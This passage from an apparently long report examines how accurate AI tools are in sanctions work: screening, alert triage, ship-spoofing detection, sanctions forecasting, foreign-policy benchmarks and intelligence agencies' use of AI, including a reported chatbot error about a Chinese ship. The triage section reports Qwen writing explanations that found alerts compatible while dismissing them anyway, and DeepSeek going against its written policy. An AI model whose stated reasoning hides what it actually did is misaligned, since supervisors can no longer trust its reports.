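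Even a score that was calibrated on the study's pairs would mislead a bank, because half of those pairs were true matches. If nine out of ten pairs that score 90 in such a set are true matches, a score of 90 raises the odds of a match from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1. In a stream of payments where one in 10,000 is a real hit, the same ninefold increase raises the odds to about 9 in 10,000, or less than 0.1 percent. Most innocent payments look nothing like a listed name and would never score 90, so the true figure would be higher, but still far below 90 percent.

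### One million payments

The rarity of real hits affects a whole screening system in the same way. Suppose a bank screens one million payments, 100 of which involve a sanctioned party. Its fuzzy matching has a recall of 85 percent and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent payments. The second column applies the Federal Reserve study's gains to these invented figures.

| | Fuzzy matching | With the study's gains |
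|---|---|---|
| Real hits flagged | 85 | 94 |
| Real hits missed | 15 | 6 |
| Innocent payments flagged | 9,999 | 800 |
| Total alerts | 10,084 | 894 |
| Precision | 0.8% | 10.5% |

Staff now read less than a tenth as many alerts, and the bank misses 6 sanctioned payments instead of 15. But about nine in ten alerts are still wrong. For at least half the alerts to be right, the bank would have to flag fewer than one innocent payment in 10,000 while still catching 94 sanctioned payments. It is unknown whether the study's gains would hold on live payments.

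A larger test produced higher scores, but the same arithmetic applies. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) uses 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources, including sanctions lists and company registers. The records can include birth dates, identity numbers and addresses as well as names, so the task is full entity resolution rather than name matching alone. Professional analysts decided whether the two records in a pair described the same person, company or ship, and software automatically added a third of the pairs based on those decisions.

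Smith and colleagues score each system by F1, which combines precision and recall. The rule-based matcher that analysts had been using scored 91.3 percent, and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 99.0 percent. But 77 percent of the pairs were true matches, so a program that answered "same" every time would have scored 87 percent.

GPT-4o's precision on this set was 98.8 percent. The published breakdown of its errors implies that it wrongly accepted about 3.9 percent of non-matching pairs. If it sorted the example bank's 10,084 fuzzy alerts with the same error rates, it would keep 84 of the 85 real hits and about 390 innocent payments, so its precision would be about 18 percent.

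Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model, recognised only 92 percent of the true matches, while GPT-4o and the old rules each recognised 99 percent. The models were instructed to look for contradictions, and they tended to treat a one-day difference in birth dates as proof of two different people. The rules had the opposite fault, giving a match score of 0.98 out of 1 to two men on a Pakistani list who shared a name but had different fathers and identity numbers.

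### People's names

Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested personal names, which Allen and Hatfield left out. Huyut works for a Turkish bank and was interested in models that a bank can run on computers inside the country. He took 7,103 entries for people on the British and EU sanctions lists and created 12,200 artificial customers, of whom 1,200 were listed people under various spellings.

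Huyut first tested an ordinary fuzzy screen with a threshold of 85. It found every listed person whose name was spelled exactly as on the list, 90.5 percent of those whose Cyrillic names were in Turkish spelling, and only 69 percent of those whose Arabic names were in Turkish spelling, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". Adding embeddings, which turn each name into a list of numbers so that a computer can find similar names, raised the last figure to 74 percent. Analysts and language models that review the screen's alerts cannot correct these misses, because a missed name produces no alert.

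Three language models then handled the alerts under a written policy. They could dismiss an alert only if the birth date clearly conflicted with the list or the name was clearly a different one. Small discrepancies in dates or spelling were not enough. For comparison, Huyut used a simple rule that dismissed alerts with clearly conflicting birth dates and passed the rest to a second investigator.

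| | Listed people dismissed, out of 1,097 | Innocent customers passed on, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| Simple date rule | 0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 21 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 0.6 |

Gemma removed almost all the unnecessary work, but it also cleared 17 people whom the date rule would have stopped. Because banks are strictly liable for sanctioned payments, the reduction in work may not justify the added risk.

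The models also failed for different reasons. DeepSeek mostly failed by treating small date discrepancies as conflicts, contrary to the written policy. Gemma often mistook a typing error for a different name. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen correctly described the name and date as compatible but dismissed the alert anyway, so a supervisor who read only the explanation would have approved of it.

Before he began, Huyut registered a safety test that a model would pass if its miss rate was no more than two percentage points higher than the rule's. All three models passed at first. He then noticed that the rule had missed some people, which should have been impossible, and traced the problem to his own program, which had given 21 listed customers birth dates that conflicted with the list. He found the mistake only because he knew in advance what the simple rule's correct result should be. When those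 21 cases are excluded, as they are in the table, no model passes.

These models are of moderate size, and Huyut ran them with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so stronger systems may do better. Names left in their original script can be even harder to match. *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Qwen model on 601 pairs of names, each pair belonging to one person. The model recognised 35.1 percent of the pairs in Latin letters and 8.5 percent in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, while rejecting nearly all pairs that belonged to different people. Huyut notes that much of that gap came from a badly placed cut-off, since the model's scores still ranked true pairs above false ones. A bank could move the cut-off, but it would first need to know that one setting does not suit every script.

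### Hidden owners

In all of these tests, someone has put two records side by side and asked whether they match. A computer can't compare every record with every other one, so it first picks out pairs that have something in common (a step called blocking) and compares only those.

For ownership, this first step is the weak one, because a subsidiary often has a name quite unlike its parent's. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, collected 54,864 pairs of companies from 10,307 corporate families. Where the names gave no sign of the relationship, the standard methods never proposed 93.2 percent of the true links for comparison, so even a perfect language model at the next step could have found at most 6.8 percent of them. Methods based on sound, on shared details such as addresses, and on embeddings did not solve the problem.

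Gupta's companies had reported their own relationships to a government registry, which Larkmoor's owner would not do. The 93.2 percent miss rate is therefore for relationships that nobody was necessarily trying to hide, and the rate is probably higher for those deliberately concealed. Investigators can do better than a name-based search when they have company filings, leaked documents or an informant, but their results then depend on those sources.

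### Payments and cryptocurrency

Software that looks for suspicious payments scores a company on how new it is, how much money passes through it, and whom it deals with. No public error rate is known for this method in sanctions cases. Banks keep their customers' data private, and they seldom learn whether a payment they reported was actually linked to Iran. Researchers can generate artificial payments instead, but these include only the kinds of money laundering the researchers thought of.

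In describing the method of its study of payments in 2024, FinCEN gives the number of transactions left after its analysts dropped the uncorroborated ones, but not the number dropped. The share dropped would have given a rough idea of how often banks' suspicions can't be corroborated. One sign the analysts looked for was a resemblance to companies OFAC had already designated, such as a shared address or the same trading partners. Looking for such resemblances will find more companies of a known kind, but it can't measure how many there are of an unknown kind.

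Cryptocurrency payments are recorded publicly without the owners' names, so analysts use clustering, which groups the addresses that one owner seems to control. If a single Bitcoin payment draws on five addresses, the payer probably held the keys to all five. If an analyst then ties one of those addresses to a sanctioned exchange, the analyst will label the whole group as belonging to that exchange. The inference fails when a service combines several strangers' money in one transaction, and a single false link can mislabel many addresses at once by merging two large groups.

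A tester needs the real owner's records to measure the error rate, and these usually come from a service that police have seized or an exchange that cooperates. A rate from one service may not apply to another that manages its addresses differently. Even a correct cluster may not show whether a sanctioned party is behind the addresses. Baker McKenzie's *FinCEN Issues Alert on IRGC Money Laundering Through Front Companies*, a law firm's summary of a May 2026 alert about Iran's Revolutionary Guard, lists front companies and digital assets among the ways the Guard launders money. If a front company held cryptocurrency, clustering might show which addresses the company controlled, but not who owned the company.

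### Ships that report false positions

Large ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The position comes from the ship's GPS receiver, but a crew loading sanctioned oil can broadcast a false position. Software can look for tracks that no ship could sail. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) searched records of more than 367,000 vessels from the winter of 2024–25 for such tracks, flagging speeds above 60 knots, positions on land, and jumps of more than 5 kilometres from where the ship should have been.

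Nobody knows the true positions of all those ships, so the researchers looked for false alarms in 22 busy ports with no reported interference. The median share of vessels flagged was below 0.1 percent, and no port exceeded 1 percent. This is the best recent figure for the task, but it covers only false alarms. The method misses false positions that stay within 5 kilometres of the expected track or last under half an hour, and it may never flag a crew that invents a plausible voyage.

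The counts also depend heavily on how strict the test is. In the Gulf of Mexico, 13 vessels met the strict test in the peak month and 1,196 met the loose one. Worldwide, Raymaker and colleagues flagged 2,663 vessels at least once under the strict test. A false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would account for about 367 of those, or roughly one in seven.

A false position also doesn't prove that a crew is dishonest. Raymaker and colleagues designed their method mainly to find transmitters that override the GPS signal for every ship in an area, and they identified 31 such zones, at least 22 of them on strong evidence. One was in the Strait of Hormuz, through which both sanctioned and lawful oil passes, so interference there could make a lawful tanker appear to jump across the map. The cause is probably external when many ships jump together, but when only one does, its crew may be faking its position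 or its transmitter may be broken, and the track may look the same either way. Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *SeaSpoofFinder*, counted an event only if several ships showed the same pattern, and still found that gaps in the data could pass their filters. They caution that AIS records alone cannot establish who was responsible. An investigator would also want a satellite image or port records.

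### When evaders change their methods

Every figure so far describes the cases in a particular test, and later cases may differ. Spelling errors in an address will look much the same next year, but sanctions evaders have a reason to stop doing whatever gets them caught. They can also learn some of what banks look for from public documents, such as the alert FinCEN (2026) issued in May to help banks recognise the Revolutionary Guard's front companies and cryptocurrency networks.

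Suppose a system catches 85 percent of front companies that use familiar methods and 20 percent of those that use a new one. If 40 percent of the companies switch to the new method, recall falls from 85 to 59 percent.

0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 20 = 59

The bank would not notice this. Companies that the system no longer catches produce no alerts, and the bank might even take the drop in alerts as a sign of success. If the bank tested the system again on its old cases, recall would still be 85 percent.

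How quickly this happens in practice is uncertain. Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026), which summarises the Treasury's announcement, reports that the methods FinCEN associates with Iranian networks stayed "relatively consistent" through 2026. The main new concern was companies registered in the Marshall Islands and the British Virgin Islands. The consistency is some evidence that old accuracy figures are still partly useful. But banks file reports on the patterns they have learned to look for, so their reports would show familiar methods even if some of the money had shifted to other ones.

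### The $14.7 billion estimate

The same caution applies to the announcement's main figure. On 23 November 2026, FinCEN put financial activity "potentially linked" to Iranian shadow banking at about $14.7 billion from January 2025 to August 2026. The total is based on activity that banks reported as suspicious, and there is no indication that an AI system produced it. The largest route, about $2.6 billion, ran from banks in mainland China to banks in the United Arab Emirates.

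FinCEN's new figure covers twenty months and averages about $735 million a month. Its earlier figure, $9 billion for 2024, averaged $750 million a month. If FinCEN counted the same way both times, the monthly flow that banks noticed hardly changed, and the new total is larger because it covers a longer period.

The total could be too high. FinCEN warned in its 2025 study that such data may include attempted payments, lawful business and transfers between accounts. The money also tends to pass through a chain of companies, for example from an oil buyer to a shell company in Hong Kong and then to another in Dubai. If $10 million is transferred three times and banks report each transfer, it can add $30 million to the total. The total could also be too low, since it leaves out whatever the banks did not notice.

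Apart from double counting, the real amount equals the reported amount multiplied by precision and divided by recall, both measured in dollars. If half of the $14.7 billion was really Iranian and banks had noticed 80 percent of the Iranian money, the true total would be about $9 billion. If 90 percent was Iranian but banks had noticed only 30 percent, it would be about $44 billion. Neither precision nor recall is known, so these percentages are invented.

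The announcement gives no range and conveys this uncertainty only through the word "potentially". Shalal (2026) kept the word when reporting the figure for Reuters in *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*. Hilotin (2026) uses "possible" in the headline, *Nearly $15 billion in possible Iranian 'shadow banking' flagged by US Treasury*, but the line beneath it describes the transactions as "tied to" Iranian networks.

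## Can AI predict what a sanction will do?

Even if OFAC is right about Larkmoor and its partners, officials still need to know whether freezing their accounts would achieve anything. To design a sanction well, they need to forecast how much it will damage the target's economy, what it will cost third countries and the country imposing it (the sender), and whether the target will change its policy. Economists have workable methods for estimating the damage and the costs, but they disagree about how often past sanctions changed a target's policy. That disagreement limits any AI system that learns from the historical record.

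There is no public record of a government relying on AI for any of these forecasts, so the evidence comes from researchers. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) notes that the US State Department has set up a hub that encourages its staff to try AI in diplomatic work, but this may involve little more than drafting cables.

### Damage and side effects

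Economists often forecast the damage from a sanction with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and barriers such as tariffs. They treat the sanction as another barrier and estimate from past cases how much trade it removes. They then use a larger model to calculate how prices and trade with other countries adjust.

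How trade adjusts to a sanction can matter more than the initial loss. In an invented example, a country sells the sender $10 billion of oil a year, and a sanction stops $8 billion of that. The country finds other buyers for three quarters of the lost oil but has to give them a 10 percent discount. It recovers $5.4 billion, so it loses $2.6 billion, and the new buyers save $600 million. If the sender pays 5 percent more to replace the oil, that costs it $400 million. A forecast that ignored the new buyers would have put the country's loss at $8 billion, about three times too high. The number of new buyers depends on who is willing to risk secondary sanctions, which is hard to predict from old trade statistics.

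Even after a sanction takes effect, its damage is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same economy without it. The Government Accountability Office's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025) estimated the effect by comparing Russia's growth from 2022 onward with that of a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other economies that together behaved like Russia's before 2022. Russia's growth was about 6 percentage points lower than predicted in 2022, but the difference was not statistically significant in 2023 or 2024. The estimate also includes the effects of the invasion itself, so a model trained to reproduce the 6-point gap would learn the combined effect of the war and the sanctions.

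The US Treasury judged that stopping Russian oil exports altogether would raise world prices and deny energy to developing economies, so the United States and its allies capped the price instead. Their companies could service shipments of Russian oil only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. GAO concluded that the cap probably helped to keep Russian production and exports stable, but that Russia's shadow fleet made it less effective. A good forecast in 2022 would have had to predict both Russia's oil trade and its evasion of the cap.

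### Forty successes or five

Researchers use past cases to predict whether a government will give in to sanctions, because no trade equation describes that decision. They build a table with one row per case and columns for what was known at the start, such as the trade between the two countries and the sender's aim. A final column records whether the sanction succeeded. A machine learning program looks for combinations of features that separate successes from failures, then estimates the probability that a new sanction will succeed. A random forest, for example, builds hundreds of decision trees on random parts of the table and averages their predictions. Computer scientists were already using Pazzani's *Economic Sanctions* dataset for machine learning in the late 1980s.

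The trouble is that the outcome labels depend on judgement. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled the best-known table, whose 1990 edition covers 115 cases since 1914. They classed 40 of them, a little over a third, as successes. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two and counted 9 or more as a success. A case with two 3s therefore succeeded, but scoring the sanctions' contribution one point lower would have reduced the product to 6 and made the case a failure.

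Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, went through the 40 successes again and accepted five.

| Pape's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct or indirect force settled the dispute | 18 |
| No evidence that the target made the concession | 8 |
| Not a case of economic sanctions | 6 |
| Indeterminate | 3 |
| Success | 5 |

Pape's count reduces the success rate of sanctions to about 4 percent. The dispute is partly about history, such as whether an army or an embargo brought a government down, and partly about what sanctions are for. Pape counts only attempts to change a government's political behaviour, so he leaves out trade disputes and efforts to weaken a rival's military. The political scientist David Baldwin had argued that a sanction partly succeeds if it harms a target that refuses to comply. Pape objects that no sanction could fail by that standard.

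Elliott and Pape continued the argument in the same journal, where Pape replied to Elliott in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Hufbauer later granted in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* that success is "in the eye of the beholder", but maintained that sanctions sometimes work.

The labels also changed between editions. *Bias and methodological change in economic sanction reconsidered* (van Bergeijk and Hossain Siddiquee, 2015) compared the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* with the third edition, from 2007, which uses 174 cases. It found that the third edition reclassified some failures as successes on unconvincing evidence. The third edition also split single episodes into several cases and redefined what counted as a contribution by sanctions, and both changes raised the success rate. It did not report these changes transparently.

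A model trained on these labels learns to predict how the people who coded the cases would have labeled them. If it gives each of the 115 cases a 35 percent chance of success, it is almost perfectly calibrated against the original labels, but it predicts eight times as many successes as Pape's labels show. Training on Pape's labels instead would not help, because they include only five successes, which are too few to learn from.

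Even if researchers agreed on the labels, they would have few cases. If they set aside a fifth of the 115 for testing, they would have 23 test cases, about eight of them successes, and a single case would change the model's measured accuracy by more than four percentage points.

Researchers also disagree about which features matter. Theory suggests that sanctions work better when the two countries traded heavily and had good relations beforehand, and worse the longer they last. More than three decades of studies have not produced a consensus on these factors, according to van Bergeijk, Demena and colleagues, in *Could the literature on the economic determinants of sanctions be biased?*

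Governments could produce better labels for future cases by writing down what each sanction should achieve and by when. GAO found that US agencies had no clearly defined objectives linked to measurable targets for their Russia sanctions. It worked out broad categories of objectives itself, partly from nearly 300 press releases. The Treasury and Commerce Departments accepted GAO's recommendation to set targets, and the State Department accepted it in part.

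### Threats, missing comparisons and remembered answers

The threat of sanctions alone can change a target's behaviour, as Early and Cilizoglu (2020) point out, so a list of imposed sanctions leaves out some successes. Suppose a sender threatens 100 governments and 40 back down. It sanctions the other 60, and 12 of those concede. The list shows a success rate of 20 percent, although the policy worked in 52 of the 100 cases. If the governments with the most to lose give in early, those that end up under heavy sanctions are unusually stubborn, and a model trained on the list may wrongly learn that costly sanctions don't work.

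The newer Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset records both threats and imposed sanctions. Bapat and colleagues (2013) used it to test many of the proposed explanations for why sanctions succeed. Only the involvement of an international institution and severe costs to the target held up consistently. But any such dataset can miss threats that diplomats make in private.

War can also make it impossible to know whether a forecast was right. According to Pape, Hufbauer and Schott told Congress in December 1990 that sanctions would probably force Iraq out of Kuwait, though perhaps only after a year or two. A US-led coalition went to war the following month.

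Language models do well at forecasting effects that researchers can measure against a comparison group. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) used them to predict 3,068 results from 39 papers, based on plans that researchers had registered in advance, and found small errors. This shows that the models contain some information about how people respond to economic interventions. No comparable test exists for sanctions, because researchers cannot impose them on governments at random.

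A language model's training text may also include the outcomes it is asked to predict. The text probably covers the Gulf War, and perhaps includes Pape's article too. If a tester asks the model to predict the outcome of the sanctions on Iraq as of December 1990, it may repeat the known outcome instead of forecasting it. Telling the model to ignore later events is a weak safeguard, because the tester can't confirm that it has. Testing it on sanctions imposed after its training text ends avoids this problem, but those sanctions may take years to succeed or fail, and by then the model will be out of date.

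### Asking a model to play a government

Researchers can also ask a language model to simulate a government. They give it a role, a briefing and usually a list of possible actions, and it chooses one and explains why. This approach doesn't require data on which past sanctions succeeded, and a user can run it a hundred times in an afternoon. But to show that it predicts anything, researchers would have to compare the model's choices with what the real government did next. Most published tests instead measure how aggressive the models are or whether they agree with people.

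Even these tests are rare. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026 and found 12 papers that evaluate AI for statecraft. Seven use games such as *Diplomacy*. Judging by their titles, none of the other five is mainly about sanctions. The screen covered only titles and abstracts, so it could have missed relevant papers, and governments may have run classified tests.

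The largest public test comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI. It has 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country can accept a border treaty it dislikes or send troops into the disputed area. Jensen and colleagues swapped countries into the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models. They stress that the questions have no objectively correct answers, so the benchmark measures a model's leanings, not its accuracy.

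The models differed most over the use of force. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the other three subjects, the differences between models were not statistically significant.

The advice also depended on which country it was for. When the only choices were force or no force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The number of options mattered too. Gemini often chose force when it had two options, but mostly chose to threaten force when it had three. An official who leaves an option off the list can therefore change the recommendation without meaning to.

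The benchmark provides little evidence about sanctions. They appear only among the middle options in some intervention scenarios, in the same category as small peacekeeping forces, military supplies and covert support, and the published results don't report sanctions separately. The models are also old. A version published in May 2026, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, kept the original seven and added DeepSeek V3, which was among the more escalatory models.

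*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, on four crisis exercises that instructors had designed for MBA students. The exercises covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Each group of students played one actor, such as Japan or the European Union, and chose one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six options. Three of the exercises had a second round. The models received the same briefings and lists as the students.

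In the first round, the models' choices matched the students' between 25 percent (Grok) and 54 percent (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. Picking at random from lists of three to six options would produce agreement of 17 to 33 percent, so the models' second-round agreement was about what chance would produce.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that the models' choices diverged from the students' as the crises became more complex, but the study's design may also explain the divergence. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, whereas the published prompt has a model answer both rounds in a single response. By the second round, the models may have been responding to a different crisis from the students. Disagreement also does not mean that a model was wrong, since the students were not experienced officials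 and nobody knows which choices would have worked.

### Does the choice of model change the advice?

The models in the CSIS benchmark differ enough on the use of force to change what an official is told. The evidence on sanctions is thinner. In the student exercises, Claude, Mistral and Qwen leaned towards sanctions and supply-chain measures, while ChatGPT, Gemini and the students leaned towards aligning economic policy with partners. This finding comes from comparing the most frequent words in the chosen actions, without a test of whether the difference was larger than chance. If the difference is real, an official could receive more coercive advice because the ministry bought Claude instead of ChatGPT.

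The same model can also give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or merely running it again, changed the decision. If Claude recommends sanctions in seven runs out of ten and ChatGPT in six, an official can't conclude anything about the two models from the difference. Comparing a single answer from each would be even less reliable.

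Some biases could persist however many times a model is run. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that all eight models in its expanded test recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. Taking the majority view of several models would not remove a bias they all share.

### Options without odds

A better use for these models is to suggest options that officials have not considered. Suppose officials want to reduce the oil money moving through Larkmoor and are already thinking of designating the company. A model might suggest targeting the exchange house in Tehran, privately warning the Hong Kong bank, asking Dubai to enforce its company registration rules, or offering the owner a way off the list in return for records. An official can reject a bad suggestion in a minute, so the model is helpful even if only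 one of the four is good (25 percent precision), as long as somebody checks each suggestion before acting on it.

Pozniak and Sania propose testing models on this kind of bounded task, which can be assessed without settling whether sanctions succeeded in 1963. Reviewers would judge whether a list of options covers the main trade-offs, stays within the law, includes alternatives that don't escalate the dispute, and answers likely objections. They could also compare lists from officials alone, a model alone, and the two together.

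The lists may still leave out ways a hostile government would try to exploit a sanction, because all six models in the student exercises explained their choices mainly in terms of stability and cooperation, with little adversarial reasoning. Officials can ask the model specifically for the target's best countermeasures, and can write their own list before reading the model's.

If the model also gives one option a 65 percent chance of making Iran change its policy, officials should ignore the number, because there is no agreed set of past outcomes to check it against.

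## How do intelligence agencies use AI, and what errors are on record?

Sanctions officials who don't use AI themselves may still act on intelligence that AI helped to write. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed this in a speech on 9 April 2026, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*.

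The often-repeated claim that no human took part in the CIA's first AI-generated intelligence report comes from Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Defense One reports Ellis saying only that AI generated it. The CIA is not known to have disclosed the report's subject, who read it, or whether an analyst checked it before it went out. It could have been a digest of foreign newspapers or an assessment of Iran's oil trade, and a mistake in the second would matter far more.

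Ellis said the CIA intends to build AI "co-workers" into all the software its analysts use within two years. These would sort incoming material, flag trends, help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards. Within a decade, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

Ellis promised that the co-worker "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but much of an analyst's thinking is deciding on the key judgements, which are the main conclusions of an intelligence report. If the software proposes that Larkmoor is "likely" a front for the exchange house in Tehran, the analyst reviews the software's conclusion rather than forming their own.

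The check against professional standards can also miss errors. Those standards, which US agencies call analytic tradecraft, require analysts to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumption and consider other explanations. A program can easily confirm that a draft describes its sources. To confirm that the description is accurate, it has to check the sources themselves, and a model that misread them while drafting may misread them again.

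### Other agencies

A national security memorandum of June 2026 told US intelligence agencies to buy AI faster and work more with commercial suppliers, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, planned to open a mission centre for AI in October and bring it to full capacity in January 2027. The account of the centre relies on an unnamed source and describes how it will be organised but not what its software will do.

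The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the military, has an older and more concrete example. In 2019 a contractor used AI on unclassified data about Chinese fentanyl trafficking and found twice as many suspect companies as human analysts working alone, according to an Associated Press article in Fortune (2024). This is close to sanctions work, but the count doesn't measure precision, because the extra companies may have included innocent ones.

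During a Pacific deployment of about 2,500 US service members, Marines used generative AI for the first time to sort foreign intelligence and warn their superiors of local threats, according to OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*.

In September 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, wrote in the *Financial Times* that their services used generative AI to summarise material, suggest ideas and pick out important information. In a 2021 paper on AI ethics, GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, proposed using the technology against trafficking networks and disinformation. In 2024 the NSA and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand issued joint advice on deploying AI systems securely, which covers attacks but not how often the systems are wrong. None of these services is known to have published an error rate for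 its own tools.

### The Chinese ship

The most detailed public account of a failure is the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published on 18 September 2026. It concerns a report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Everything known about how the report was written comes from anonymous sources.

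The chain began when an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked an AI chatbot about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The exact question is not public, and retellings of CNN's story differ on what it concerned. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the analyst asked the chatbot to analyse the manifest. According to Ornedo's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (2026), the question was about intelligence reporting on the manifest. If Ornedo's version is right, the chatbot may never have had the manifest itself.

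The chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications or other electronic signals) and concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst did not catch the mistake and used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command and circulated widely. The report was "formatted like any other", according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, so its readers had no visible sign of where the conclusion came from.

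Commanders then planned to intercept the ship. All four sources described the plan, according to the extract of CNN's story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and a third source said military aircraft were in the air. The phrases that made headlines, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", both came from a single source.

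Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the interception. CNN did not report what prompted the closer look, which is the most useful missing detail. The discovery would be reassuring if it came from a routine check that catches every such report, but not if one officer happened to ask the right question.

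CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Which kind it was may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

### Responses and later reporting

Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon declined to comment to CNN. A Defense Department official later told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning".

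Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked in a letter for investigations by inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they also wanted to know whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed. The letter isn't independent confirmation of the episode, because it cites "a public report" and refers to "potential AI-hallucination", though Warner, as the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, might have access to classified information about it. No inspector general is known to have published findings since.

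*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, relies on CNN for the facts and adds no evidence about the ship. One of the Chinese experts it quotes, Tian Feng, recommended the traditional remedy of checking information against several sources. The chatbot had apparently already drawn on several sources in this case, but the check requires several sources that each support the conclusion.

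CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, and that the military has no common rules for catching AI mistakes when it identifies targets. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which covers an audit by the Government Accountability Office.

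### Four ways to get a document wrong

The published facts about the ship episode fit several kinds of error, each of which needs a different check, though press accounts mostly call it a hallucination. For example, a manifest might list forty vacuum pumps for a factory in Iran. Uranium enrichment plants use vacuum pumps, but so do food packaging companies.

- **Fabrication.** The model reports that the manifest lists uranium centrifuges. No such line exists, and a reviewer who searches the manifest for it will find nothing.
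- **Misreading.** The manifest also lists "centrifugal pumps", which move water, and the model reports them as centrifuges. The citation leads to a real line, so a reviewer has to read the line and not just confirm that it is there.
- **Wrong inference.** The model reports forty vacuum pumps correctly and concludes that they are for a weapons programme. Every cited fact is true. The reviewer needs to know what else the pumps are used for.
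- **Missing context.** The model has no access to a file showing that the buyer packages pistachios. Its conclusion may be reasonable given what it had, and the manifest alone will not reveal the mistake.

CNN's wording, that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material", best fits a misreading or a wrong inference, though it could also describe a fabrication. Nobody outside the government can tell which it was without the manifest and the chatbot's answer. Requiring a citation for every statement would have exposed a fabrication but might have missed a wrong inference.

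People misread documents too. CNN wrote that officials examined a report "put together by a special operations command analyst" and discovered the use of AI. A day later, The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credited the discovery to a special operations command analyst, mistaking the person who made the error for the one who caught it.

In a far worse case from the same war, a US missile strike hit a school in Iran in late February 2026 and killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that an intelligence analyst's note had been missed and that military computer systems did not exchange information, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. CNN's sources, cited by Military Times, said that US Central Command had built the target coordinates from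 outdated DIA intelligence that did not show the school.

The public evidence does not establish that an AI model's own error caused the strike at Minab. In their letter, the senators, again citing public reports, attribute the use of old data in the strike to an AI targeting platform, but a human planner with the same old file could have chosen the same building. The military used AI to select targets in large numbers in that war, so the software may have increased the number of targets that people had to check.

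### How often language models make these errors

No public test uses classified reports, so the measured error rates come from news, medicine and banking. The tests also define errors differently, so they are more useful for showing that each kind of error occurs than for ranking the kinds of error.

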